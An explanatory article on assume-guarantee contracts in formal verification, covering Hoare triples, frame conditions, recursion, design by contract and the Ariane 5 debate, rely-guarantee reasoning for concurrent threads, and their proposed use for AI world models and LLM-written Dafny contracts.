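# Assume-guarantee contracts: proving things about a system from proofs about its parts

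## Systems, environments and specifications

An assume-guarantee contract is a statement about one part of a larger system. It pairs an assumption about the part's surroundings with a guarantee about what the part does while that assumption holds. For example, a pump's contract might be that it delivers 40 litres a minute as long as its supply voltage stays between 220 and 240 volts. Computer scientists and engineers use such contracts to prove properties of a large system from separate proofs about its parts. They have applied the method to programs, circuits, aircraft and cars, and some AI safety researchers now want to apply it to mathematical models of the world in which an AI system acts. Combining the proofs about the parts is difficult because the parts belong to one another's surroundings, so the proof about each may depend on what the others do.

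### Components and behaviours

A component is one part of a system. It has inputs, outputs and a set of possible behaviours, and can be a procedure in a program, a chip, a braking system, or a mathematical model of any of these. Its environment is everything that interacts with it, including the other components. For example, the environment of a car's brake controller includes the driver, the road, the wheel sensors and the engine. The sensors and the engine are also components, and the brake controller is part of their environments.

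A behaviour (many authors say "trace") is one complete history of the values of the variables over time. For a vehicle with the variables speed and position, a behaviour is a full record of both from the start onwards. In *Composing Specifications* (1993), Abadi and Lamport treat every behaviour as infinite. Even a halted computer's behaviour continues, with no further visible changes. They also keep track of who makes each change, because two different devices can display exactly the same sequence of values. In their example, a clock circuit raises a counter, waits for an acknowledgement, and raises the counter again, while an "anti-clock" sends the acknowledgements and relies on the rest of the circuit to raise the counter. A description of a component therefore has to specify which changes the component makes (the outputs) and which its environment makes (the inputs).

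A specification is the set of behaviours that count as correct. A component meets the specification if every behaviour it can produce is in the set. Whether a behaviour is correct therefore doesn't depend on the component's other behaviours. Abadi and Lamport point out that a specification can require an average response time below one millisecond within any single run of at least 10,000 requests, but not over all the runs the system might have had, because no single run can violate that requirement.

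Composition joins components into a system, and on this view the system's behaviours are those that all the components allow. Suppose a heater allows only histories in which the room warms up while the switch is on, and a thermostat allows only histories in which the switch goes on below 18 degrees. When the two are connected, only histories that meet both conditions remain. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007), in *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems*, build their theory on this operation, after adjusting the components' descriptions so that they cover the same variables.

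Adding a component to a system can only rule out histories, so a property that one component has in all its behaviours, whatever its environment does, is also a property of the whole system. But nearly every useful guarantee about a component depends on what its environment does. Abadi and Lamport mention a circuit that expects a 0 or a 1 on its input wire. If it receives a voltage halfway between, it may behave bizarrely, and its designer can hardly guarantee otherwise.

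### Safety and liveness

A safety property requires that something bad never happens, for example that a vehicle's speed never exceeds 20 m/s. If the vehicle violates this property, it does so at some moment, an observer who has watched up to that moment knows it, and nothing the vehicle does later can undo the violation.

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as "the vehicle eventually reaches its destination". No finite observation can refute it, because a vehicle that has not yet arrived may still do so. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) turns this into a formal definition, under which a property is a liveness property if every finite beginning of a history can be extended to a history that satisfies it. With a deadline, as in "the vehicle arrives within an hour", the property becomes a safety property, because a vehicle still on the road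 after 61 minutes has violated it.

Many specifications combine safety and liveness. For example, a program that must stop with the right answer must never stop with a wrong one (safety) and must eventually stop (liveness). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property can be split into a safety property and a liveness property, and observed that the two call for different proofs. To prove safety, one typically shows that a condition holds at the start and that every step preserves it. To prove liveness, one typically finds a quantity that keeps decreasing and cannot decrease forever.

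Safety properties alone make poor specifications because, as Abadi and Lamport remark, a system that does nothing satisfies all of them. A parked vehicle, for instance, never exceeds 20 m/s. Much verification work still concerns safety properties, as does the example below.

### Why not check the whole system at once

The most direct way to verify a system is to have a computer look for a violation in every state the system can reach, where a state is the value of every variable at one moment. This is the basic idea of model checking, and it works well for small systems. *State explosion* (Tripakis, 2019), a set of course slides, gives the example of a digital circuit with ten one-bit memory elements, which has 1,024 states and is easy to check. A program with three 32-bit integers has more than 10^28 states, and an array of ten such integers has about 10^96.

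Connecting components multiplies their numbers of states, just as adding variables does. Ten components with 1,000 states each can have 1,000^10, or 10^30, joint states. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 32 trillion years to check them all. If each component can be examined on its own, there are only 10,000 states to check.

The argument is a little weaker than it looks from the figures, because many joint states may be unreachable and some model checkers do not visit states one at a time. These checkers store huge sets of states in a compact symbolic form, and have verified systems with as many as 10^120 states. For other systems, however, the compact form grows exponentially, again mainly because many interacting components are composed. Symbolic storage therefore raises the limit on system size but does not remove it. *Compositionality of Lyapunov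 functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) describes assume-guarantee reasoning as a central tool of model checking, and this remaining limit is one reason it has become so.

Another reason, unrelated to computing time, is that often nobody has the whole system to analyze. Car and aircraft makers buy subsystems from suppliers who use different design methods and hardware, and each supplier's engineers make assumptions about the rest of the product that they never write down. In *Contracts for System Design*, Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2018) attribute to such hidden assumptions faults that are discovered only during integration, when corrections are very expensive. They reprint industry figures from 2008 in which 63% of integration, test and verification tasks in the automotive sector ran late, against about 30% of architecture and specification tasks. The figures are old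 and do not isolate hidden assumptions as the cause, but they show that delays were more common when parts were being combined and tested than when they were being specified.

### World models and submodels

So far the thing to verify has been a machine or a program. To verify what a machine does to its surroundings, one needs a description of the surroundings too. A world model is a mathematical description of the surroundings in which a system will act, against which someone checks the system's safety. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, make it one of three ingredients of a proposed approach to AI safety. The world model answers questions about what would happen if the AI system produced a given output. A safety specification fixes which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier supplies evidence, ideally a proof, that the system meets the specification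 relative to the world model. (They use "safety" in the broad, everyday sense, so their specifications may include liveness properties.)

Such a proof is about the model, and *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) stresses that whether the model fits the world is a separate question. Dalrymple and colleagues ask that the model, where feasible, be an over-approximation, meaning it allows every behaviour of the real system and possibly more. If all the model's behaviours are acceptable, all the real system's behaviours are too, because the model includes them.

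A large world model will be made of submodels, such as a model of a sensor or of a vehicle's motion. Real systems combine step-by-step digital control with continuous physical motion, and conventional components with neural networks, as Ammann notes in *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 thesis of a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Different specialists describe these in different mathematical languages, and the programme is looking for a common foundation for combining them. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect to assemble large models from smaller ones, and to model some parts, such as sensors, far more rigorously than others, such as human society.

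Like other components, submodels have inputs, outputs and behaviours, and when people connect them, their numbers of states multiply. It would be convenient to verify each submodel once, separately, and combine the results. The question is then what those results imply about the model built from the submodels.

### A sensor and a vehicle

An automated vehicle, for example, has a sensor that reports the distance to an obstacle and a controller that uses these reports to drive. The world model has two submodels, one for the sensor and one for the controller together with the vehicle.

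An engineer has proved that, in the sensor submodel, the error in the reported distance stays within 1 m while the vehicle's speed stays within 20 m/s. Speed would matter if, for example, each report could be up to 0.05 seconds old, because a vehicle travels 1 m in that time at 20 m/s and further at higher speeds.

This statement is a contract. Its assumption is the bound on speed and its guarantee is the bound on error. Both are conditions on every moment of a behaviour, as in the contracts of *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025). A component meets a contract if it satisfies the guarantee in all of its behaviours in which the assumption holds. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) states the same condition. At 25 m/s the sensor's error could be 2 m or 200 m and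 the sensor would still meet its contract. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) calls an environment valid if it satisfies the assumption, so a valid environment for the sensor is any vehicle that keeps within 20 m/s.

A sensor's contract may assume that the vehicle keeps to a speed limit, but the assumption does not force the vehicle to do so. Abadi and Lamport stress this point with the example of a keyboard. A designer may assume that the user never presses two keys at once, and the keyboard then has to work correctly only for users who comply. Nobody could build a keyboard to a specification that required users to comply, because a keyboard cannot control what its user presses. In the same way, the sensor cannot slow the vehicle down, so writing the speed limit into its contract only makes clear that someone else has to enforce it.

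Contracts also determine when one part can replace another. For example, a supplier might offer a new sensor whose error stays within 0.5 m while speed stays within 30 m/s. Its contract assumes less about the vehicle and guarantees more about the error than the old one, so it can replace the old contract in any argument that used it. This relation is called refinement ("dominance" in the 2007 report by Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone). One contract refines another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less, so every component that meets the refining contract also meets the original. The contract for a sensor accurate to 0.1 m but only up to 15 m/s does not refine the original, because at 18 m/s the original guarantees an error within 1 m and the new contract guarantees nothing.

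To rely on the sensor's guarantee in the complete model, we first have to discharge its assumption, that is, prove it from the guarantees of other components or from an assumption about the surroundings of the whole system. Sometimes this is easy. If the vehicle's motor could not push it past 18 m/s on any road, the speed bound would hold regardless of what the sensor reported. This would discharge the sensor's assumption, so the error would stay within 1 m.

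This vehicle has a stronger motor, and the controller limits its speed. Under its contract, the controller-and-vehicle submodel keeps the speed within 20 m/s as long as the error in the reported distance stays within 1 m. One possible reason for this condition is that the controller works out the speed from how quickly the reported distance shrinks, with a margin for errors of up to 1 m. With larger errors, it could underestimate the speed and accelerate past the limit.

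| Submodel | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | speed within 20 m/s | distance error within 1 m |
| Controller and vehicle | distance error within 1 m | speed within 20 m/s |

Each submodel's assumption is the other's guarantee. The sensor's assumption holds if the controller's guarantee does. But the controller's guarantee holds only while the error is within 1 m, which is what the sensor guarantees. This reasoning is circular, which in most subjects would invalidate the proof.

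Both of these circular contracts are satisfied if the vehicle always stays within 20 m/s and the reports are always accurate to 1 m. They are also satisfied if, from the first moment on, the vehicle travels at 30 m/s and the reports are off by 1.5 m. In that case the sensor's assumption about speed and the controller's assumption about accuracy are both false throughout, so neither component violates its contract. Even if both engineers' proofs are correct, it is therefore still an open question whether together they establish that the speed stays within 20 m/s and the error within 1 m.

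## Preconditions and postconditions for single procedures

The oldest contracts describe pieces of a program that start, run and finish. It is mostly easy to see which piece relies on which, because whatever a piece relies on has already happened when it starts. Hoare's 1969 paper *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* introduced the notation now written as `{P} S {Q}` and called a Hoare triple. S is a piece of program, P (the precondition) is a condition on the variables before S runs, and Q (the postcondition) is a condition on them afterwards. The triple is true if, whenever S starts with P true and finishes, Q is true at the end. So P is an assumption about whatever ran before S, and Q is a guarantee.

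*Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic* (Apt and Olderog, 2019) traces the idea to Alan Turing, who in 1949 wanted programmers to write down assertions that someone else could check one at a time, and to Robert Floyd, who attached assertions to flowcharts in 1967. Hoare's rules apply to ordinary program text, so a proof can follow the structure of the program.

Hoare's sequencing rule covers one piece of code running after another. If `{P} S1 {R}` and `{R} S2 {Q}` are true, then so is `{P} S1; S2 {Q}`. For example, if x is at least 0, then `x := x + 1` leaves x at least 1. If x is at least 1, then `y := 100 / x` leaves y at most 100. So if x starts at 0 or more, running both statements in order leaves y at most 100. The middle conditions don't have to match exactly, because another of Hoare's rules allows a stronger precondition or a weaker postcondition in any true triple. The first piece only has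 to guarantee at least what the second assumes, and this is the simplest way to discharge an assumption.

Hoare's example program divides x by y using repeated subtraction. He proved that if the program stops, x equals y times the quotient plus the remainder, and the remainder is less than y. His theorem has no precondition, so it also covers y = 0, in which case the program subtracts zero forever. The theorem is still true because it only concerns runs that finish. This kind of result is usually called partial correctness. Total correctness also requires that every run that starts with the precondition true finishes. Hoare acknowledged that his rules gave no way to prove that a program stops.

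### Checking each call against the contract

Hoare also saw that this could help with large programs, because a proof that a subroutine meets its postcondition whenever its precondition holds can serve as a lemma in the proof of any program that calls the subroutine. Any other subroutine that meets the same conditions can take its place.

Present-day verifiers check the body of each procedure once, by assuming the precondition and proving the postcondition. At each call, the verifier proves that the precondition holds and then assumes the postcondition, without checking the body again. A procedure with 500 callers therefore needs only one proof of its body, and if a programmer rewrites the body, the callers' proofs remain valid as long as the contract stays the same.

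For example, a procedure might add an item to a buffer of limited size. In its contract, `old(...)` means the value at the start of the call.

```
insert(b, x)
  requires b.count < b.capacity
  ensures  b.count = old(b.count) + 1
  ensures  b.items[old(b.count)] = x
{
  b.items[b.count] := x
  b.count := b.count + 1
}
```

If the buffer's slots are numbered from 0 to capacity − 1, the precondition ensures that the first line of the body writes to a slot that exists. Both postconditions then follow from the two assignments.

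Suppose a caller creates an empty buffer with capacity 2 and inserts 5, 7 and 9. At the first call, the verifier must prove 0 < 2, which is true, and it may then assume that the count is 1. At the second call it proves 1 < 2, and the count becomes 2. At the third it would have to prove 2 < 2, which is false, so it reports an error at that line of the caller. The proof of `insert` still stands. The programmer can fix the caller by making the third call only if the buffer has room, which ensures that the precondition holds.

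### What a procedure leaves unchanged

The check at the second call in this walk-through assumed, without justification, that the capacity was still 2. The contract doesn't guarantee that. A different `insert` could meet both postconditions and also shrink the buffer or erase the earlier items. Since the verifier uses only the contract at a call, it has to allow for these possibilities, and it would reject even a caller that inserts just 5 and 7.

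A contract needs a frame condition, which limits what the procedure may change. Apt and Olderog quote an early example from 1971, Foley and Hoare's specification of the sorting program Quicksort, which requires the program to sort one segment of an array and leave the elements on either side unchanged. They also proved that the result is a rearrangement of the original elements. Without that condition, a program that filled the segment with zeros would have counted as sorting it.

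In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, programmers list what a procedure may change in a `modifies` clause, because listing everything it leaves unchanged would be impractical in a program with thousands of variables. The verifier checks the procedure's body against this list and assumes at each call that everything else stays the same. The clause for `insert` would name the whole buffer, so the contract would still need two more lines stating that the capacity and the earlier items are unchanged.

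Pointers make this harder, and Hoare had already named them in 1969 as an area of real difficulty. If b and c are two names for the same buffer, inserting into b also changes c, even though the program text of the call never mentions c. Separation logic, which John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed around 2000, deals with this by adding a new connective to the language of conditions. `P * R` means that the memory divides into two parts with nothing in common, one satisfying P and the other R. The logic then has a frame rule:

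from `{P} S {Q}`, conclude `{P * R} S {Q * R}`.

The rule is sound because a triple in separation logic also implies that S touches no existing memory except the part that P describes. (S must also not assign to any ordinary variable in R.) So a proof about `insert` that mentions only b also holds in a program with a thousand other buffers. If b and c are the same buffer, `P * R` is false, because one piece of memory can't lie in both parts, and the rule yields nothing about c. All this assumes that no other thread changes the memory while the procedure runs.

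### Recursion

When a verifier checks the body of a recursive procedure, it uses the procedure's contract at each inner call, even though that contract is what it is trying to prove. Hoare's 1971 rule for recursive procedures allows this circular reasoning. If the body meets the contract on the assumption that the inner calls do, the procedure meets the contract.

This is sound by induction on call depth. A call that returns can have made only finitely many nested calls, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of them. A call of depth 0 makes no inner calls, so the proof about the body applies to it without the assumption about inner calls. A call of depth 1 makes inner calls only of depth 0, which meet the contract, so the proof applies to it as well. The same step works for depth 2, depth 3 and so on. The argument also covers two procedures that call each other, if one assumes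 both contracts while checking both bodies and counts calls to either procedure towards the depth.

The induction covers only calls that return. If a procedure's entire body is a call to itself, we can use Hoare's rule to prove that it meets any postcondition, even 0 = 1. This is true as a statement of partial correctness, because no call ever returns. But if we used the same circular argument for termination, assuming that the inner call returns and concluding that the outer one does, we would reach the false conclusion that the procedure terminates.

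Termination is a liveness property, so its proof needs a decreasing quantity. Apt and Olderog give a rule in which this quantity is a non-negative integer, and the verifier may assume the contract only for recursive calls that have a smaller value of it. *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (2025) uses the example of McCarthy's 91 function, which it describes as a basic test for verifiers. The function f(n) returns n − 10 if n is over 100, and f(f(n + 11)) otherwise. Its contract is that it returns 91 for every n up to 100, and n − 10 above that. A suitable decreasing quantity is 101 − n, or zero once n exceeds 101.

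For n up to 100, the inner call has the argument n + 11, so the termination measure, which decreases as the argument increases, is smaller for that call. The outer call's argument is the inner call's result, which we know only from the contract. It is 91 if n is below 90, and n + 1 if n is between 90 and 100. Both are greater than n, so the measure is smaller for the outer call too. The termination proof therefore depends on the guarantee of the inner call, which it can assume because the measure is smaller for that call.

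Procedures can rely on each other's contracts because every call that returns has a finite depth, so a proof can use induction on that depth. The sensor and the controller in the earlier example run side by side and never return, so a proof about them needs induction on something other than call depth.

### Replacing one procedure with another

In object-oriented programs, you often can't tell from a call which version of a procedure will run. A call to a list's `find`, for example, may run the version defined by any of several subtypes. *A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping* (1994), by Barbara Liskov and Jeannette Wing, sets out when such a call is safe. The subtype's version may have a weaker precondition and a stronger postcondition, but not the reverse.

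Suppose the original `find` requires a sorted list that contains the item, and returns some position where the item occurs. A version that also works on unsorted lists and always returns the first such position can replace it. A faster version that requires a list without duplicates cannot replace it, because a caller who has checked only that the list is sorted may pass it one with duplicates. This is refinement again, applied to procedures. Liskov and Wing also restricted how an object can change over its whole history. If objects of the original type never change once created, a subtype must not add a method that changes them, even if every method it inherits still meets its contract.

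### Design by contract

A contract can be useful without a proof. Bertrand Meyer designed the Eiffel language so that programmers write preconditions and postconditions as part of each procedure, and the compiler can turn them into checks that run with the program. He called the method design by contract, and *Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) presents it mainly as a way to make software more reliable. A failed precondition means the bug is in the caller, and a failed postcondition means it is in the procedure. Eiffel also has Liskov and Wing's rule built in, since a subclass can change an inherited precondition only by adding alternatives and an inherited postcondition only by adding requirements.

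Run-time checks take much less effort than proofs, but each one covers only the run in which it executes. Their value became the subject of a dispute over a rocket.

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 launcher broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the unit that measures the launcher's attitude and movement, whose software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. The software tried to convert a floating-point number called the horizontal bias to an integer type too small to hold it. The unit shut down its processor, as its specification required for any such error, and the backup unit, which ran the same software, also failed. The computation served no purpose after lift-off. Engineers had identified seven variables at risk of this error and protected four. They left the horizontal bias unprotected because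 they believed it was physically limited or had a large safety margin.

Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, called this a "reuse specification error". The limit had been right for Ariane 4's trajectory, but nobody had stated it in the code. Jézéquel and Meyer proposed the precondition `horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias` and argued that with contracts the crash would "probably" not have happened. Testing with the checks switched on might have caught the violation. The checks could also have stayed on in flight, though the two doubted that the computer had time to run them. They thought documentation mattered most, because any competent reviewer would have compared each call with the precondition and seen that Ariane 5 did not satisfy it.

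Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, disagreed at every step. The proposed precondition checks an integer, but the failure occurred during the conversion to an integer, before the check could run. The precondition also accepts every negative number, including those too large in magnitude for 16 bits. Reviewers could not have compared the limit with Ariane 5's flight, because the unit's specification did not include the trajectory. Switching on the checks during tests would not have helped either, since no test subjected the unit to that trajectory. An integrated test of the whole system would have exposed the fault without contracts. Jézéquel replied that the original paper had been "much less ambitious" than Garlington took it to be.

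Garlington seems right about this precondition, but the Inquiry Board's findings support a contract for the whole unit rather than for one conversion routine. The Board noted that the unit's specification listed no operational restrictions, and concluded that listing them would have revealed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory. Those restrictions would have been the unit's assumptions. Someone would still have had to check them against the trajectory data, which the project partners had agreed to leave out. Written assumptions would at least have been a reason to ask for it.

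### Contracts in programming languages today

Several verifiers now prove that code in practical use meets its contracts. SPARK does this for a subset of Ada, Frama-C for C, and Verus for Rust, whose ownership rules already prevent many pointer problems. A Dafny contract can include preconditions, postconditions, frame conditions and a quantity used to prove termination (*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, 2026). Dafny's verifier turns the annotated program into logical formulas and passes them to an automated prover. Amazon Web Services rewrote its authorization engine in Dafny and proved that the new version behaves like the old one.

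A proof about a procedure depends on the verifier and the compiler, and researchers have found bugs in Dafny's verifier and compiler that could undermine its results. *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* addresses this with a verifier and a compiler for a subset of the language, each with a checked proof of correctness.

A contract can also be too weak. *DafnyCert* (2026) gives the example of IronFleet, a verified distributed system whose specification did not require each request to take effect exactly once, although the program ensured this. A separate tool, IronSpec, found ten specification bugs in six verified Dafny systems, and each would have let an incorrect program pass. To show that a contract is weak, *DafnyCert* supplies a second program that also meets it, and an input on which the two programs give different outputs. For the first version of `insert` above, the second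 program could be one that erases the earlier items.

The draft of the next C++ standard, C++26, adds run-time contracts, its most controversial feature, which let programmers attach preconditions (`pre`) and postconditions (`post`) to functions. According to Sutter (2026), in *C++26 is done (again)!*, the standards committee voted to ship the draft in March 2026, but the international approval ballot then failed, mostly over contracts. In November the committee voted to keep them, 111 to 9 with 8 abstentions. It also added a label for contracts that must always be enforced, so that the program cannot continue past a violation, whatever settings the rest of its code uses. A second ballot should follow. According to Sutter (2026), in *Trip report*, the committee has already adopted contracts on functions that subtypes can override for the following standard, C++29.

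### Contracts written by language models

Writing contracts takes a lot of skilled work, so researchers have tried using language models to write them. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Local Success Does Not Compose*, built a benchmark called DafnyCOMP to test whether models can write contracts that fit together. They chained two to five functions so that each one's output was the next one's input, produced 300 programs this way that Dafny could verify, and deleted the contracts. The models had to write contracts that let Dafny verify the whole program again.

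The best model succeeded on only 3.67% of programs at the first attempt and on 7% within eight attempts. In the most common type of failure, one function's postcondition was missing or slightly too weak to imply the next function's precondition, and the problem spread down the chain even though each contract looked reasonable by itself.

Xu and colleagues contrast a verification rate of 3.69% on DafnyCOMP with more than 58% on earlier benchmarks of single functions. Not all of that gap is due to composition. They picked functions with complicated control flow, and one of the earlier benchmarks, DafnyBench, set a different task by deleting assertions and loop invariants rather than contracts. For the conference version, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) expanded the benchmark to 400 programs with more varied call patterns, and scores were even lower. The best model verified 2% of the chained programs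 within eight attempts.

These figures probably understate what current models can do, because the first version tested models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet. In *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025), the newer Claude Opus 4.5 solved 94% of 849 verification tasks from Rust systems, and 87% of 460 tasks without the helper lemmas. Those tasks mainly require proving contracts that people have already written, so they don't show whether the model could write contracts that fit together.

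Models can also check code function by function without formal contracts. In *Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (2026), a model summarizes each function in ordinary language and uses the summary to analyze the functions that call it. On one set of memory-safety tests, this reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's false positives from 153 to 96 without losing any of its 897 true positives. With a smaller Qwen model, false positives rose from 63 to 137. If a summary omits a condition, the error can carry over to every function that relies on it, with no prover to reject the call.

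## Rely and guarantee conditions for concurrent programs

Threads are pieces of a program that run at the same time and share memory. A Hoare triple for a thread is only true if nothing else changes the thread's variables while it runs, so triples for separate threads can't simply be joined. Suppose x starts at 0, one thread runs `x := x + 1` and another runs `x := x + 2`, each in one indivisible step. Both `{x = 0} x := x + 1 {x = 1}` and `{x = 0} x := x + 2 {x = 2}` are true when each thread runs alone. Joining them would imply that x ends up equal to both 1 and 2, when it actually ends up equal to 3.

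### Testing proofs for interference

Owicki and Gries (1976), in *An Axiomatic Proof Technique for Parallel Programs I*, showed when triples for separate threads can be combined. One first proves each thread correct as if it ran alone, with an assertion before every statement and another at the end. One then proves that each statement S preserves each assertion A of another thread, written `{A ∧ pre(S)} S {A}`, where pre(S) is the assertion just before S. If all these checks succeed, the proofs are interference-free. Then, if every thread's precondition holds when the parallel program starts, every thread's postcondition holds when it finishes.

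The two triples above fail this test, because `x := x + 2` makes the assertion x = 0 false. Weaker assertions pass:

| Statement | Assertion before | Assertion after |
|---|---|---|
| `x := x + 1` | x is 0 or 2 | x is 1 or 3 |
| `x := x + 2` | x is 0 or 1 | x is 2 or 3 |

One of the four checks covers the case where x is 0 or 2 and the second thread is about to run. The second thread's assertion rules out 2, so x must be 0. The second thread then sets x to 2, which the first thread's assertion allows. The only value that satisfies both final assertions is 3.

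This is much less work than checking every order in which the threads' steps might run. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, but Owicki and Gries's method needs only 220 checks. The number of checks still grows with the number of threads, and ten threads of 100 steps each need about 900,000.

A more serious problem is that the method is not modular. As Apt and Olderog point out, the test requires the code of every thread. Nobody can complete it until every thread is written, and changing one statement means testing it against every assertion in the other threads.

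### Putting interference into the contract

In *Development Methods for Computer Programs Including a Notion of Interference* (1981), Jones included interference in each thread's specification. His *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs* (1983) objects to Owicki and Gries's method because its final test may expose a mistaken assumption after people have already built on it. Jones wanted programmers to settle such assumptions before writing the threads.

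Cliff Jones added two conditions to a thread's precondition and postcondition. The rely condition limits the steps the thread's environment may take, and the guarantee condition limits the steps the thread itself may take. Each relates the state before a step to the state after it, so `t' ≤ t`, where `t'` is the value of `t` after the step, allows steps that lower `t` or leave it unchanged. The notation `{P, R} C {G, Q}` puts the assumptions (precondition P and rely R) to the left of the program C and the promises (guarantee G and postcondition Q) to the right.

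The guarantee applies even to threads that never finish. *Operational methods in semantics* (2025) compares a program that loops forever with one that sets x to 0 and then loops forever. Both meet every postcondition because neither ends, but only the first meets a guarantee to change nothing.

The parallel rule, in its modern form, is:

```
from      {P1, R ∪ G2} C1 {G1, Q1}
and       {P2, R ∪ G1} C2 {G2, Q2}
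conclude  {P1 ∧ P2, R} C1 ∥ C2 {G1 ∪ G2, Q1 ∧ Q2}
```

R describes the steps taken by everything outside the pair, and ∪ means "a step of either kind". The first thread has to tolerate steps from outside the pair and from the second thread, so its rely is R ∪ G2. Every step of the pair is a step of one of the threads, so the pair's guarantee is G1 ∪ G2.

The rule also requires every assertion in a thread's proof to be stable under that thread's rely. An assertion is stable if no environment step that the rely allows can make it false. This requirement replaces Owicki and Gries's check, testing assertions against a condition in the contract instead of another thread's code. A programmer can therefore replace the second thread without looking at the first thread's proof, as long as the new thread satisfies G2 and the rest of its contract.

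Researchers are still working out the algebra of these conditions. *Distributive Laws for Parallel Composition in Rely-Guarantee Concurrency* (2026) treats relies and guarantees as commands and looks for laws that distribute them over the threads of a parallel program, much as x(y + z) = xy + xz distributes multiplication over addition. A rely condition alone does not distribute in general, because each thread is also exposed to the other's steps.

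### A search with a falling bound

Jones's main example is a parallel search for the first array element that has some property. Suppose the array X has slots 1 to N and we want the first positive element. One thread checks the even slots and another checks the odd ones. They share a bound t, which starts at N + 1 and then holds the lowest position where either thread has found a positive element.

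```
even thread                          odd thread
i := 2                               j := 1
while i < t do                       while j < t do
  if X[i] > 0 then t := min(t, i)      if X[j] > 0 then t := min(t, j)
  i := i + 2                           j := j + 2
```

We assume that each update of t is one indivisible step and that nothing outside the two threads changes X or t. Each thread guarantees that X does not change and that t either stays the same or drops to the position of a positive element. Each thread relies on the other's guarantee.

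The proof for the even thread uses two assertions:

1. If an even slot below i holds a positive element, t is no higher than that slot.
2. Either t is N + 1 or X[t] is positive.

Both assertions are stable. The odd thread can only lower t, so the first stays true, and it only moves t to the position of a positive element, so the second does too. The even thread's own steps also preserve both. The even thread stops when i ≥ t, a condition that is stable because t never rises. Then t is no higher than any even slot with a positive element, since the first assertion covers the slots below i and the rest are at or above i, and therefore at or above t. The odd thread's proof gives the same result for odd slots. Together with the second assertion, this means that t is the position of the first positive element, or N + 1 if there is none.

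The condition `i < t` is not stable, so it may no longer hold after the even thread tests it. Suppose N is 8, the positive elements are in slots 3 and 4, and the program uses `t := i` instead of `t := min(t, i)`. The even thread finds that slot 4 is positive, the odd thread lowers t to 3, and then the even thread sets t to 4. The even thread has broken its guarantee by raising t, and the program returns the wrong answer.

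Jones considered two ways of updating the bound t safely. One gives t to a separate task that receives proposed values and keeps the lowest. In the other, which Owicki and Gries had used, each thread writes only its own bound and reads both. The second design reduced modularity because each thread now relied on its own bound staying unchanged. The original rely condition on t does not imply this, so Jones had to prove again that the threads were compatible.

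Jones's other example has more interference. One task merges and looks up groups of equivalent items, stored as trees, while another runs forever and shortens the trees. The second task guarantees that every item keeps the same root, and relies on the first to change only roots. Jones was surprised by how little coordination the tasks needed.

### Why the mutual reliance is sound

In the search, each thread's guarantee implies the other's rely, so the reasoning is circular. It is sound by induction on the number of steps the program has taken. Before the first step, neither thread has broken its guarantee. Now suppose that all steps so far have kept to the guarantees and the even thread moves next. The odd thread has done only what the even thread relies on, so the even thread's proof applies, and its next step also keeps to its guarantee. The same argument applies when the odd thread moves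 next.

This only works if a thread's proof shows that the thread never breaks its guarantee first. Showing that the thread keeps its guarantee if the environment complies forever would not be enough. Arlt and Vafeiadis (2026), in *RGSep under Release/Acquire Consistency*, build this into their definition of a correct thread. A thread is safe for n + 1 steps if it causes no error now, satisfies its postcondition if it has finished, keeps to its guarantee in any step it can take next, and is safe for n more steps after any such step or any environment step its rely allows.

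The sensor and the controller in the earlier example could both violate their guarantees at the first moment. Two threads whose preconditions hold cannot do this, because one of them would have to violate its guarantee first.

The induction does not show that threads finish. Jones's 1983 rules didn't handle deadlock, in which threads wait for each other forever. Owicki and Gries gave a rule for termination that requires each loop to have a decreasing quantity that no other thread may increase. In the search, t − i works for the even thread, because the odd thread can only lower it. But Apt and Olderog report that later researchers found a simple parallel program that never terminates, although the method can be used to prove that it does.

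### Two increments and auxiliary variables

Suppose x starts at 0 and both threads run `x := x + 1`, again in one indivisible step. The result is 2, but we can't prove this with assertions about x alone. Both preconditions must allow x = 0. Since either thread may go first, both must also allow x = 1, so that they still hold after the other thread's step. But if both allow 1, the check requires both to allow 2, then 3, and so on. The strongest postcondition we can prove is therefore that x is at least 1.

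The value of x doesn't always show which threads have run here, as it does in the program that adds 1 and 2, because x = 1 could mean that either has. Owicki and Gries solved this with auxiliary variables, which exist only for the proof. Two such variables, a and b, start at 0. The first thread sets a to 1 in the same indivisible step as it increments x, and the second does the same with b. The first thread relies on the second not to change a, the second relies on the first not to change b, and each relies on the other to preserve x = a + b. At the end a and b are both 1, so x is 2. The program never uses a or b to decide what to do or to compute x, so we can delete them and the result still holds.

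Auxiliary variables make the method complete in the sense that, given enough facts about the data, it can prove every true partial-correctness triple for the language Owicki and Gries studied. Qiwen Xu, Willem-Paul de Roever and Jifeng He proved a similar result for rely-guarantee rules in 1997. But completeness does not help anyone find the auxiliary variables, and they can expose a thread's internal progress in its contract. Leslie Lamport argued in *Control Predicates Are Better than Dummy Variables for Representing Program Control* for assertions that refer directly to each thread's position in its code, though these expose the same kind of information.

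### Computing the conditions automatically

Cormac Flanagan and Shaz Qadeer described thread-modular model checking in 2003. Their algorithm explores one thread at a time and records how it changes shared memory. It then explores the other threads with those changes applied, which may produce new changes, and repeats this until no new changes appear. The recorded changes serve as the guarantees, so nobody has to write them.

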